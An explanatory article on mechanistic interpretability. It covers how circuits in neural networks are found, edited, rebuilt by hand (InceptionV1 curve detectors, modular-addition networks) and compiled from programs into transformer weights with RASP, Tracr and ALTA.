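# Writing and editing the internal circuits of neural networks by hand: what interpretability makes possible and what it does not

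## What is a circuit in a neural network, and what counts as writing or editing one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out which computations a trained neural network performs, and where inside the network they happen. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called gradient descent sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error and moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The trained network may recognise dogs or complete sentences, but it comes with no source code that shows how. If researchers could recover something like source code from it, they could also change or write parts of the network directly, as programmers do with code, instead of gathering data and training again.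 Researchers have tried this on modern networks since about 2020, and in 2026 they began using language models to do it.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" is now used rather loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces it to Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, who wanted to distinguish his group's work from the popular method of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. The paper identifies four current uses of the term. The broadest covers all interpretability research, and the strictest requires a causal claim about the steps between input and output. The strict sense matters for editing because editing a network means acting on a hypothesis about what causes its behavior.

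### Weights, activations and the hope of 2020

Almost every network repeats one basic step. A layer takes a list of numbers z, multiplies it by a matrix W and adds a list b, called the bias. Say W has rows (2, 3) and (1, −1), and b is zero. The input z = (1, 1) gives Wz = (2 + 3, 1 − 1) = (5, 0). W and b are weights, or parameters, which are set by training and stay the same for every input. The lists (1, 1) and (5, 0) are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Between these steps, the network applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A single entry in a layer's output is a neuron.

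In March 2020 a group at OpenAI began the Circuits thread, a series of articles on what such numbers mean in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, where a feature is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and the third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. A direction here means a weighted combination of neurons. For example, if a feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 0) contains that feature at strength 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.

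A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them, often fewer than a dozen features in these early studies. One InceptionV1 neuron detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. A larger circuit detects dogs' heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later neuron responds to either. Once you know what the features are, the essay argued, "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." The group backed this up by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand. They also proposed that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change, which is still the right test.

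Olah and colleagues found many small weights around the curve detectors whose role they did not understand, and they accepted that a claim about a circuit covers much less than the behaviour of a whole model. The most serious problem was that, in the layer right after the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. It works because a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, and because cars and dogs seldom appear together. As a result, a single neuron can have several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them represents 25 connections. Editing one direction also disturbs any features that overlap with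 it.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the later experiments use language models, and nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the start of the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, and each part computes a result from the stream and adds it back in. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the update, apart from some rescaling, as x′ = x + attention(x), followed by x″ = x′ + MLP(x′). So at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier parts have added. Whatever one part adds stays in the stream until another part cancels it.

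Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that a head has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens get weight, and the value and output matrices determine what the head takes from those tokens and adds at the current position. An editor can therefore, in principle, change what a head copies without changing which tokens it attends to. The best-known attention heads are induction heads. Given the sequence ABABA, they find the B that followed an earlier A and make B the likely next token.

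The MLP part works on each position separately. Each of its neurons has one vector that determines which pattern in the stream activates it and another that it adds to the stream when active, so it behaves a bit like a rule that adds one direction when another is present. This makes an MLP neuron easy to write by hand. Trained neurons are harder to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with them than with attention. This is partly because so many neurons share the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

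### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers find out which parts of a network matter for a behaviour by interfering with them one at a time. Ablation switches off a component or a direction, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, so that researchers can see what gets worse without it. Patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from Hanna, Liu and Variengien. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or higher, and rarely with 17 or lower. The researchers measured the difference in probability between the two kinds of ending, then patched in activations from similar sentences that give no reason to avoid any particular ending. They found that late MLP layers do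 the comparison, using information from earlier attention heads that pick up the "17".

Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning. Their algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each connection's value in turn with its value from the altered sentence. If the model's predictions barely change, it deletes the connection. On the year task it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, all of which people had already found by hand. The size of the remaining change in predictions measures faithfulness, meaning how well the proposed circuit reproduces what the full network does on that task. However, the algorithm works with attention heads and MLP layers, which are far coarser than features, and the circuit it finds can depend on how one intervenes. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on tiny transformers whose weights were generated from a program by fixed rules,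 so they knew the correct circuits in advance. The algorithm did poorly on these with patching but recovered the circuits perfectly when zeros replaced the patched values.

For finer units, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to represent an activation vector as a combination of directions from a list, and then to rebuild the vector from them. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the vector. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of too many directions at once, so only a few are active for any input, and many of those match something a person can name. The rebuilt vector is never exact, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate until the rebuilt activations no longer reflect what the original model does. The computation required also often limits the method to a few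 layers.

### Four ways to intervene

People use "editing a network" for several quite different things.

- *Changing activations at run time.* The weights stay as training left them, and extra code alters the activations while the network runs. The commonest form adds a steering vector, which one can get, as *MidSteer* (2026) describes, by subtracting the average activation on inputs without some concept from the average on inputs with it. Remove the extra code and the original model is back.
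- *Changing existing weights.* The editor overwrites some of the numbers in W or b and saves a new model. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) touches the same numbers, but there an optimiser picks the change.
- *Inserting a new component.* Here someone grafts a hand-written or compiled part, such as an MLP neuron with two chosen vectors, into a trained network. The part has to use directions that the rest of the network already uses, which no optimiser will arrange for it.
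- *Writing a whole network.* There are no trained weights to start from, so there is nothing to fine-tune. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), for example, a language model produces a word list and a script that turns hand-written files into weights, with no gradient training and no fitting to data.

A language model can be the editor in any of the last three. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) calls this weight-space programming, a term taken from a report by Takehi and colleagues. It means that a general-purpose language model reads, writes or edits another network's weights directly, without an optimiser.

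All four differ from fine-tuning in that a person chooses the changes. In fine-tuning, a person supplies examples and a measure of error, and the optimiser determines which weights change and by how much. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between training weights and editing them by a stated operation, such as an addition or the removal of a direction. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an editor who can run the network as often as they like can try a thousand changes and keep the best, which is a slower form of optimisation.

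### When an activation edit is also a weight edit

Changing activations and changing weights are less different than the list suggests. The earlier layer turned (1, 1) into (5, 0). Adding the steering vector (1, 2) to its output gives (6, 2), and so does setting the bias to (1, 2) instead. The two changes also give the same result for every other input. For example, (0, 1), which used to give (3, −1), gives (4, 1) either way. *Why Steering Works* (2026) states the general rule that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as adding it to the bias.

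*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) appears to contradict this, because it maintains that weights cannot absorb a constant offset, but the disagreement is only over whether "weights" includes biases. A bias can add the offset, but no change to the matrix W can, since the input (0, 0) gives (0, 0) whatever W contains. Elhage and colleagues note that a model without biases can imitate a bias if one dimension of the input always equals 1. The equivalence holds only if the vector is the same everywhere, so a fixed bias cannot reproduce steering that applies only to certain tokens or prompts.

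Removing a direction, by contrast, changes the matrix itself. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The output (5, 0) contains v at strength 3, as computed earlier, and subtracting 3v = (1.8, 2.4) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along v. Replacing W by (I − vvᵀ)W does this in advance for every input. Multiplying a vector by vvᵀ gives the part of it that lies along v, and the identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, so I − vvᵀ keeps everything except the part along v. In the example the new matrix has rows (0.8, 2.4) and (−0.6, −1.8), and it maps (1, 1) to (3.2, −2.4), as before. The two methods agree for every input z because Wz − v(vᵀWz) = (W − vvᵀW)z. Any bias must also be multiplied by I − vvᵀ. In a transformer, so must every other matrix that adds to the residual stream, including the matrix of token vectors, or else v comes back through one of them.

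Weight changes in general have no such exact equivalent. If an editor adds a matrix ΔW to W, the output shifts by ΔWz, which depends on the input z. In the simplest case ΔW = uaᵀ, a matrix built from two vectors. With u = (1, 2) and a = (1, 0), the input (1, 1) gets the shift (1, 2) and the input (0, 1) gets no shift. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes this as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) extends the correspondence to other weight updates, but only to first order, so it can fail when the change is large. The dependence on the input is useful to an editor because a change to W can shift the output for some inputs and leave it unchanged for others, which a fixed vector cannot do.

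### How to tell whether an edit worked

Suppose someone edits GPT-2 Small to reverse the year rule, so that the model prefers earlier years. The first test is efficacy, which is whether the model now favours 16 and below after "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The second is specificity, which is whether the edit left unrelated behaviour alone. An edit that also stops the model from writing grammatically or counting upwards fails the second test, however well it reverses the year rule.

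It is harder to make an edit generalise to new wordings and situations, such as a sentence about a siege that began in 1517 and ended in 15-something, and a high score on the target task does not guarantee that it will. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), language models edited weaker models without gradients, and the runs that finished did about as well as fine-tuning. But the edits held across different wordings only when the editing model was told in advance that those wordings would count towards its score.

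The remaining test is whether someone predicted the edit's effect from an account of the mechanism, as Olah and colleagues wanted, or tried many edits and kept one that worked. Ahmed raises this about weight-space programming in particular, since an edit that lifts a benchmark score may owe its success entirely to search. A good result can't settle the question, because there is more than one way to reach an answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined steering vectors built from average activations in two models. The vectors changed the answers, producing 54% and 82% of the reference effect, but they had to be 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in the model's activations when the input changes. At the size of that typical change, they did very little. The steering therefore worked without recreating the state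 that the model normally passes through.

An edit found by search can still be useful, but testing gives us grounds to trust it only on the inputs we tested. A correct account of the mechanism also gives us some reason to predict what will happen on other inputs.

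## Can a circuit found in a trained network be rebuilt by hand?

A strict way to test an explanation of a circuit is to write new weights from the explanation alone and see whether the copy behaves like the original. If nobody tunes the new weights against a score, a match can't be the result of optimization. People have done this for a few small circuits. The best-known example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in the Circuits thread. The cleanest is modular arithmetic, where the whole network can be written as a formula.

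### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The fifth layer of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, so as a curve rotates, one neuron's response fades while the next one's grows. Brightness and texture make little difference. The network developed these curve detectors even though training only rewarded it for sorting photographs into categories.

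Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Six rely on examining the trained network, for example by drawing artificial curves and recording how strongly each neuron responds. The seventh relies on rebuilding the circuit by hand, which *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, and each neuron detects the same pattern wherever it appears. The weights connecting an earlier detector to a later one form such a grid, which is 5 by 5 for the curve detectors. A positive weight at a point in the grid means that the later neuron responds more strongly when the earlier one detects its pattern there, and a negative weight means that it responds less.

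The circuit begins with Gabor filters, which respond to small patches of light and dark at a particular angle. The next stage combines these into crude line detectors, from which the network builds better line detectors and the first small curve detectors. By the fourth layer, the network has early curve detectors much like the final ones, except that they also respond faintly to the same curve rotated 180 degrees. The fifth layer builds the final detectors mainly from line and early curve detectors, and they no longer respond to the rotated curve.

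One rule accounts for most of the important weights. A detector gets positive weights from simpler detectors wherever their pattern runs along the shape it detects. For example, a curve like the top of a circle is level at its highest point, so the weights from the horizontal-line detector are positive at the top centre of the grid. Further right the curve slopes down, so the positive weights there come from the detector for lines that slope down to the right. On the left they come from the detector for the opposite slope. Early curve detectors feed the full curve detectors in the same way, with positive weights along the arc if they respond to a similar orientation and negative weights if they respond to the opposite one.

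To get the detector for a curve turned by 90 degrees, you turn both the grid and the orientations of the detectors that feed it by 90 degrees. The trained network has this symmetry at every stage, at least approximately. The symmetry cuts the amount one has to understand by a factor of about 50, and it is a large part of why the circuit could be rebuilt.

Olah wrote the first version of the copy, and Cammarata expanded it for publication. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe it as a clean-room reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, in which a small Python program filled in the weights. In software, a clean-room program does the same job as another without copying its code. Here it meant setting around 50,000 weights without consulting the trained values. Olah had already studied the original at length, so the copy still relied on what he had learned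 from those values. But a short program can't store 50,000 arbitrary numbers, so if the weights it produces work, its rules must capture something real about how to detect curves.

Cammarata and colleagues showed the artificial and natural neurons synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, then compared their responses. They concluded that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones, a modest claim that seems right. A barely visible change in a curve's orientation or curvature can shift the natural neurons' activation by several standard deviations, and a comparison of overall response patterns could easily miss this flaw. A copy could therefore respond to curves in the right general way without being sensitive to the same small changes.

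The harder test is to put the copy inside the real network, where later layers have to use it. Neel Nanda recalls in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, that the group inserted the hand-coded neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no figure, and "mostly" is hard to interpret without one because a large network can often lose ten neurons and still classify most photographs correctly. To know what the copy contributed, you'd want to compare the network's accuracy with the original neurons, with the copies, and with neither.

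The hand-written detectors also cannot handle the wide range of colours and textures that the natural ones can. They leave out two other properties of the natural detectors, which respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colours and slightly more strongly when small lines stick out from it at right angles. Some of the small unexplained weights in the trained circuit may do nothing useful, but others may make the detectors work on real photographs, which contain far more than clean arcs. *200 COP in MI* includes hand-coding a version that handles colour among its open problems.

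The ten curve neurons that the group identified leave gaps in the orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill some of these gaps but are not apparent from individual neurons. So even a faithful copy of every curve neuron would have been an incomplete copy of how InceptionV1 represents curves. The rebuild did not reveal this because it was compared only with the neurons that people had already picked out.

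Even with those reservations, the result is impressive for a network nobody designed to be readable, but it covers only a small and favourable part of it. Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. He added that nobody yet completely understood any non-trivial neural network.

### Addition on a clock face

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours numbered from 0. After p − 1, the count returns to 0, so with p = 5 the sum 3 + 4 is 2. This task is much simpler than vision, and researchers have both an account of what trained networks do to solve it and a formula that produces working weights.

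Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113 and found that it adds using sine and cosine waves. It first places each number n on a circle, as the pair cos(θn) and sin(θn), where θ = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times you go round the circle as you count from 0 to p.

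Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and the middle of the network can do that by multiplying:

- cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa)cos(θb) − sin(θa)sin(θb)
- sin(θ(a + b)) = sin(θa)cos(θb) + cos(θa)sin(θb)

The last step applies the same kind of identity again to give each candidate answer c the score cos(θ(a + b − c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer always gets the highest score. For 3 + 4 with p = 5 and k = 1, the score is cos(2π(7 − c)/5), which is 1 at c = 2, 0.31 at c = 1 and c = 3, and −0.81 at c = 0 and c = 4. The network doesn't need a separate step to carry or subtract 5, because angles that differ by a full turn have the same cosine.

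One wave is enough in principle, but trained networks use several. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985. Small errors in a trained network can easily hide a gap of 0.0015. Choosing a different single frequency doesn't help, since it produces the same scores in a different order. Adding a second frequency widens the gap, because wrong answers that score close to 1 on one wave score noticeably lower on the other. With frequencies 1 and 10, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores about 1.85, so the gap is about a hundred times as large. In the p = 5 example, the scores from k = 1 and k = 2 add up to 2 for the right answer and to −0.5 for every wrong one.

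Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and also removed waves from the trained model. They found that it depended on only a handful of frequencies.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking Modular Arithmetic*, wrote a solution in closed form, which means that a formula gives every weight. His network is simpler than a transformer. It has a single hidden layer, and each neuron in that layer squares its input. Given two fixed shifts φ and ψ, a neuron computes

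h = (cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ))²

and adds h × cos(θc + φ + ψ) to the score of each answer c. Squaring the sum is a way to get the product of the two cosines, which is what the identities above require. If you multiply everything out, each neuron contributes ½cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is the wanted score, along with several unwanted terms. The unwanted terms all change with φ or ψ, and the wanted one doesn't. So with enough neurons at different shifts, the unwanted terms cancel and the wanted ones pile up.

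Gromov used many neurons with random shifts, so the cancellation is approximate and improves with the network's width. For p = 5, nine neurons make it exact if the shifts φ and ψ each take the values 0, 120 and 240 degrees in every combination. Each neuron has ten input weights, one for every value of a and of b, and five output weights, so the whole network has 135 weights. Its score for c is exactly 4.5 × cos(2π(a + b − c)/5). For 3 + 4, the score is 4.5 at c = 2, 1.39 at c = 1 and 3, and −3.64 at c = 0 and 4. The network gets all 25 possible sums right without any training.

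This is a more complete success than the curve detectors, because there are no colours or textures to leave out and one can check every input. But Gromov's formula is not a copy of Nanda's transformer. The transformer has attention heads, and its MLP neurons replace negative numbers with zero instead of squaring, so it has to compute products less directly. The formula shows that the wave method works and that one can write it down. Gromov also found that networks of his own kind learn weights of this wave-like form when trained by gradient descent, which is better evidence about trained networks than the formula is.

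### Same answers, different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on modular addition can get the right answers in different ways. Some use the method Nanda described, which the paper calls the Clock, while others use a method it calls the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places a and b on a circle, but it then takes their midpoint instead of multiplying. The midpoint's direction from the centre depends on a + b, as the correct answer does. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are, which is irrelevant to the correct answer. The score for c is |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

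The difference shows in sums that have the same answer. With p = 5, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. At frequency k = 1, a Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case, while a Pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1, 0.81 for 3 + 4 and only 0.31 for 0 + 2. At k = 2, the last two scores swap. A Pizza network therefore gets an extra benefit from using several frequencies, because one can be strong where another is weak.

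Zhong and colleagues found that fairly small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned from the same data, and that some networks ran more than one method in parallel. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these methods are variants of a single, more abstract procedure rather than different algorithms. That may well be the better description for a general theory of how networks learn to add, but an editor needs the less abstract one, because a change designed for a network that multiplies may do something else in a network that averages.

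### An explanation that nobody rebuilt

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, a programmer's blog post, describes a network with 422 weights and biases that adds two eight-digit binary numbers and drops any ninth digit. In the first layer, the weights roughly double from one binary digit to the next and are much the same for both numbers. A neuron with such weights computes the sum as an ordinary quantity, which its activation function then turns into a wave. The later layers combine the waves and sharpen them into zeros and ones. The programmer had expected to find something like the logic gates in a computer chip.

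The explanation makes sense, because each binary digit switches on and off at regular intervals as you count upwards. One can even write the solution by hand. If s is the sum and its digits are numbered from k = 0 on the right, then −sin(π(s + ½)/2ᵏ) is positive exactly when digit k of s is 1. For s = 2, which is 10 in binary, it gives −1 for digit 0 and 0.71 for digit 1. Eight neurons with a sine activation could therefore compute the answer, one for each digit. When the programmer retrained the network with a sine function in the first layer, the weights came out as fractions of π, as one would expect from this formula.

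However, the post does not test whether the network can be rebuilt by hand. The programmer repeatedly rounded weights to nearby simple values during training and let the optimiser correct any resulting errors, which makes a network easier to read but does not show that anyone could have written it. The reported test of "all 32,385 possible input combinations" also does not cover every input, since there are 65,536 ordered pairs of eight-bit numbers. The account of the main mechanism holds up, but some of the output digits relied on odd mixtures of waves that the post describes without fully explaining. A rebuild from the stated rules would have been informative for those digits.

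### What a successful rebuild proves

A rebuild shows that an explanation is sufficient to produce the tested behaviour. Writing weights that work is much harder than seeing a curve in a grid of weights and telling a plausible story about it. It forces you to settle details that a description in words can leave vague, such as how strongly a detector should suppress the opposite orientation.

Giving the same answers as the original network doesn't show that a rebuilt circuit works in the same way. If a trained network learns the Pizza and someone builds a Clock by hand, the two will agree on all 25 inputs when p = 5. Even checking every answer would not reveal that the Clock is the wrong explanation of the trained network. Comparing the scores would, because only the Pizza's depend on a − b. A good rebuild should therefore match the original's internal values as well as its output. The curve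 work did fairly well by this standard because it compared the responses of individual neurons deep inside a classifier, though it used simple drawings to do so.

A rebuild also does not show that the explanation is complete. The original may use extra information that matters only on inputs left out of the test, as the curve detectors do with colour. Olah and colleagues said that even all seven of their arguments did not fully exclude some rare second kind of image that also makes the neurons fire.

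Finding out what the original network uses requires intervening on it, because a hand-written copy can't provide that evidence. In one of Olah's examples, removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made InceptionV1 misclassify animals that faced right, which is evidence that the network relies on the detector. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method developed at the research organisation Redwood Research, replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. If performance drops, the explanation has missed something. *200 COP in MI* proposes this test for the curve circuit but warns that it would take real conceptual work, because precisely controlled pairs of images are much harder to make than pairs of sentences.

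A sufficient but incomplete explanation of how a network detects curves is enough to build a new curve detector. But if you edit how an existing network handles curves, the parts that the explanation leaves out will still affect the result.

### No comparable rebuild from a language model

No one appears to have published work in 2025 or 2026 in which they rebuilt a circuit from a trained language model by setting all its weights by hand and showed that the copy could replace the original. Researchers have found many circuits in language models, but they normally test them by ablation and patching, which keep the trained weights.

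The nearest candidates for a hand rebuild come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers then pruned these models to isolate the part responsible for each of several simple tasks. Many of the remaining neurons corresponded to natural concepts, and the few connections between them were straightforward to interpret. These circuits seem like a good starting point for a rebuild. Pruning is not itself a rebuild, because it removes unneeded weights but leaves the rest at their trained values, without requiring anyone to explain why a weight is 0.8 rather than 0.3.

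One programmer has applied a tool to two of those circuits, one that closes quotation marks and one that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The tool searches for a short Python function that does the same thing as the circuit, then tries to prove that the two agree on every input up to a fixed size. Within that limit, the proof is stronger than any comparison on samples. But the result is a program rather than a set of weights, and it matches the pruned circuit, which only approximates the full model.

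Language models may be harder to rebuild. The person who rebuilt the curve detectors could work out one orientation and rotate it to get the others, and the person who wrote the addition network could use one formula for every number. It isn't clear what similar shortcut would work for language. Bracket depth has a regular structure that a handwritten circuit can exploit, but a circuit that recalls countries' capitals has to store a separate fact for each country.

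## Can a program be compiled into weights, and the result placed inside a trained model?

If a task is easy to program, such as checking whether brackets match, one could put the program into a network directly instead of searching for a circuit in a trained one. Compilers can now turn short programs into transformer weights by fixed rules, with no training data and no need to set the weights by hand. The programmer can then say what every number in the network is for. Placing the result inside a trained language model is harder, because none of the model's existing weights use the new part.

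### A programming language with a transformer's limits

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each input token. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0.

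An elementwise operation works on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2 for the input "hi". To move information between positions, the programmer uses two operations that together act as an attention head. `select` compares positions in pairs and marks those that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions. To reverse a word, the program selects, for each position, the position equally far from the other end and copies its letter.

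RASP leaves out operations that a standard transformer cannot do. For example, it has no loop that repeats until a condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a later layer than the variables it uses, so a reader can work out from a program how many layers and heads are enough for its task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and on seven of them the best network was more than 99.5% accurate. The program for reversing a sequence requires two layers, and when they removed one, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%.

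Sorting was an exception, as having one fewer layer hardly mattered. The smaller networks had apparently learned instead to count how often each possible token occurred and work out the order from the counts. So a RASP program shows one way a transformer can do a task, but a trained transformer may do it differently, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

### From program to weights

RASP originally produced only a plan of heads and layers. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied a compiler that produces the weights. One of their examples finds, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program has three lines:

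- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the marked positions.

Tracr works out which operations depend on which. It then lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and maximum input length in advance. It translates each operation into an MLP or attention block from a hand-designed library, arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and fills in the weight matrices.

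Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. If a variable has a few distinct values, such as the token, Tracr gives it one dimension per value and puts a 1 in the dimension for the current value. If it is a quantity, such as a fraction, Tracr stores it as a number in a single dimension. This model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input, made up of the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two are for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and they start empty.

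The layers alternate between attention and MLP. The first attention layer does nothing here, because the program has to compute `is_x` before it can average it. The first MLP layer reads the dimension for the token "x" and writes 1 into `is_x` wherever it finds one. The second attention layer then does the averaging, and the last MLP layer does nothing. On the input "x a c x", this gives:

| | x | a | c | x |
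|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Values that the attention head averages | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An attention head gives every position a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get weights that add up to 1. Every position therefore gets some weight, so Tracr uses extreme scores to make the weights of unselected positions negligible. At the "c", the first three tokens score 100 and the last one scores 0, so the first three get a weight of 1/3 each and the last gets practically nothing. Every input also begins with a special token that scores 50 in this head. Its weight is negligible if the head selects anything else, but it gets practically all the attention if the head selects nothing. The head's value and output matrices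 take only `is_x` from the selected positions and write the average into `frac_prevs`.

The same weights work for any other input within the chosen vocabulary and length. For "a x x c", they give 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

Weiss and colleagues use this running fraction to check brackets. For each kind of bracket, they subtract the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. The difference must never be negative and must end at zero. On "([)]", the round brackets give 1, 1/2, 0, 0 and the square ones give 0, 1/2, 1/3, 0, so both kinds balance. Ordinary code would not allow these overlapping brackets, but this version of the task, called Shuffle-Dyck, lets each kind balance independently.

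Some simple-looking programs need rewriting before Tracr can compile them. Suppose a head should attend to tokens that meet condition A or condition B. If you add the scores for the two conditions, tokens that meet both score 200 and tokens that meet one score 100, so the head gives almost no attention to the second group. Lindner and colleagues prove that no choice of scores solves this in general. Combining the variables into one that has a separate value for every pair avoids the problem, but two variables with 10 values each then need 100 dimensions instead of 20.

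### What happens when a compiled model is compressed

Compiled models don't use superposition, since every variable has its own dimensions even when nothing is using them. To test what happens when variables have to share dimensions, Lindner and colleagues put a single matrix between the residual stream and all the layers, so that each layer read from and wrote to a smaller stream. They trained only this matrix, using gradient descent, and kept the compiled weights fixed. Training penalised wrong answers and any departure from each layer's original output.

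The fraction model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the answer mostly kept separate directions. The dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, which makes sense because the program only checks whether a token is "x". The dimensions for positions overlapped, which is expected under superposition because a token can occupy only one position at a time.

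Compression worked less cleanly on a program that sorts numbers by working out each number's position and then moving it there. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the compiled model. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed one seems to have stored the position as a single quantity.

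This happened even though the optimiser could change only one matrix and training explicitly rewarded preserving each layer's output. If someone compiles a program into a network and then refines it with gradient descent, the source code may no longer describe exactly what the network does. Anyone who later edits the network from the source code could then write a target place in a format the network no longer uses.

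### Loops and sums of any length

Fixed depth is a serious restriction for addition. In 999 + 1, the carry has to move from the last digit to the first, and longer numbers can always need more steps. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this restriction with a language that allows loops. Its compiler produces a transformer in which every layer has the same weights, so running one more layer is like repeating the loop once more. The program can also specify when to stop.

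One of their programs checks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own digit. In each pass, the next position combines its digit with the result from its left neighbour. For the string 1, 0, 1, the results after two passes are 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means the whole string has an even number of ones. The program for addition needs N + 2 passes for numbers of up to N digits, so adding 10-digit numbers takes 12. Shaw and colleagues tested it on samples of numbers from 1 to 50 digits long and found no errors.

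ALTA also makes the MLP layers smaller. Tracr handles a function of several variables by making a table of every combination of their values. A table for recognising 1,000 five-letter words needs 26⁵ rows, or almost 12 million. ALTA lets the programmer write one rule per word and leave out all the other combinations. This makes much larger programs practical, including one that solves SCAN, a test in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The variables in that program have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, yet the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden MLP neurons. However, it needs up to 512 layers for the longest commands.

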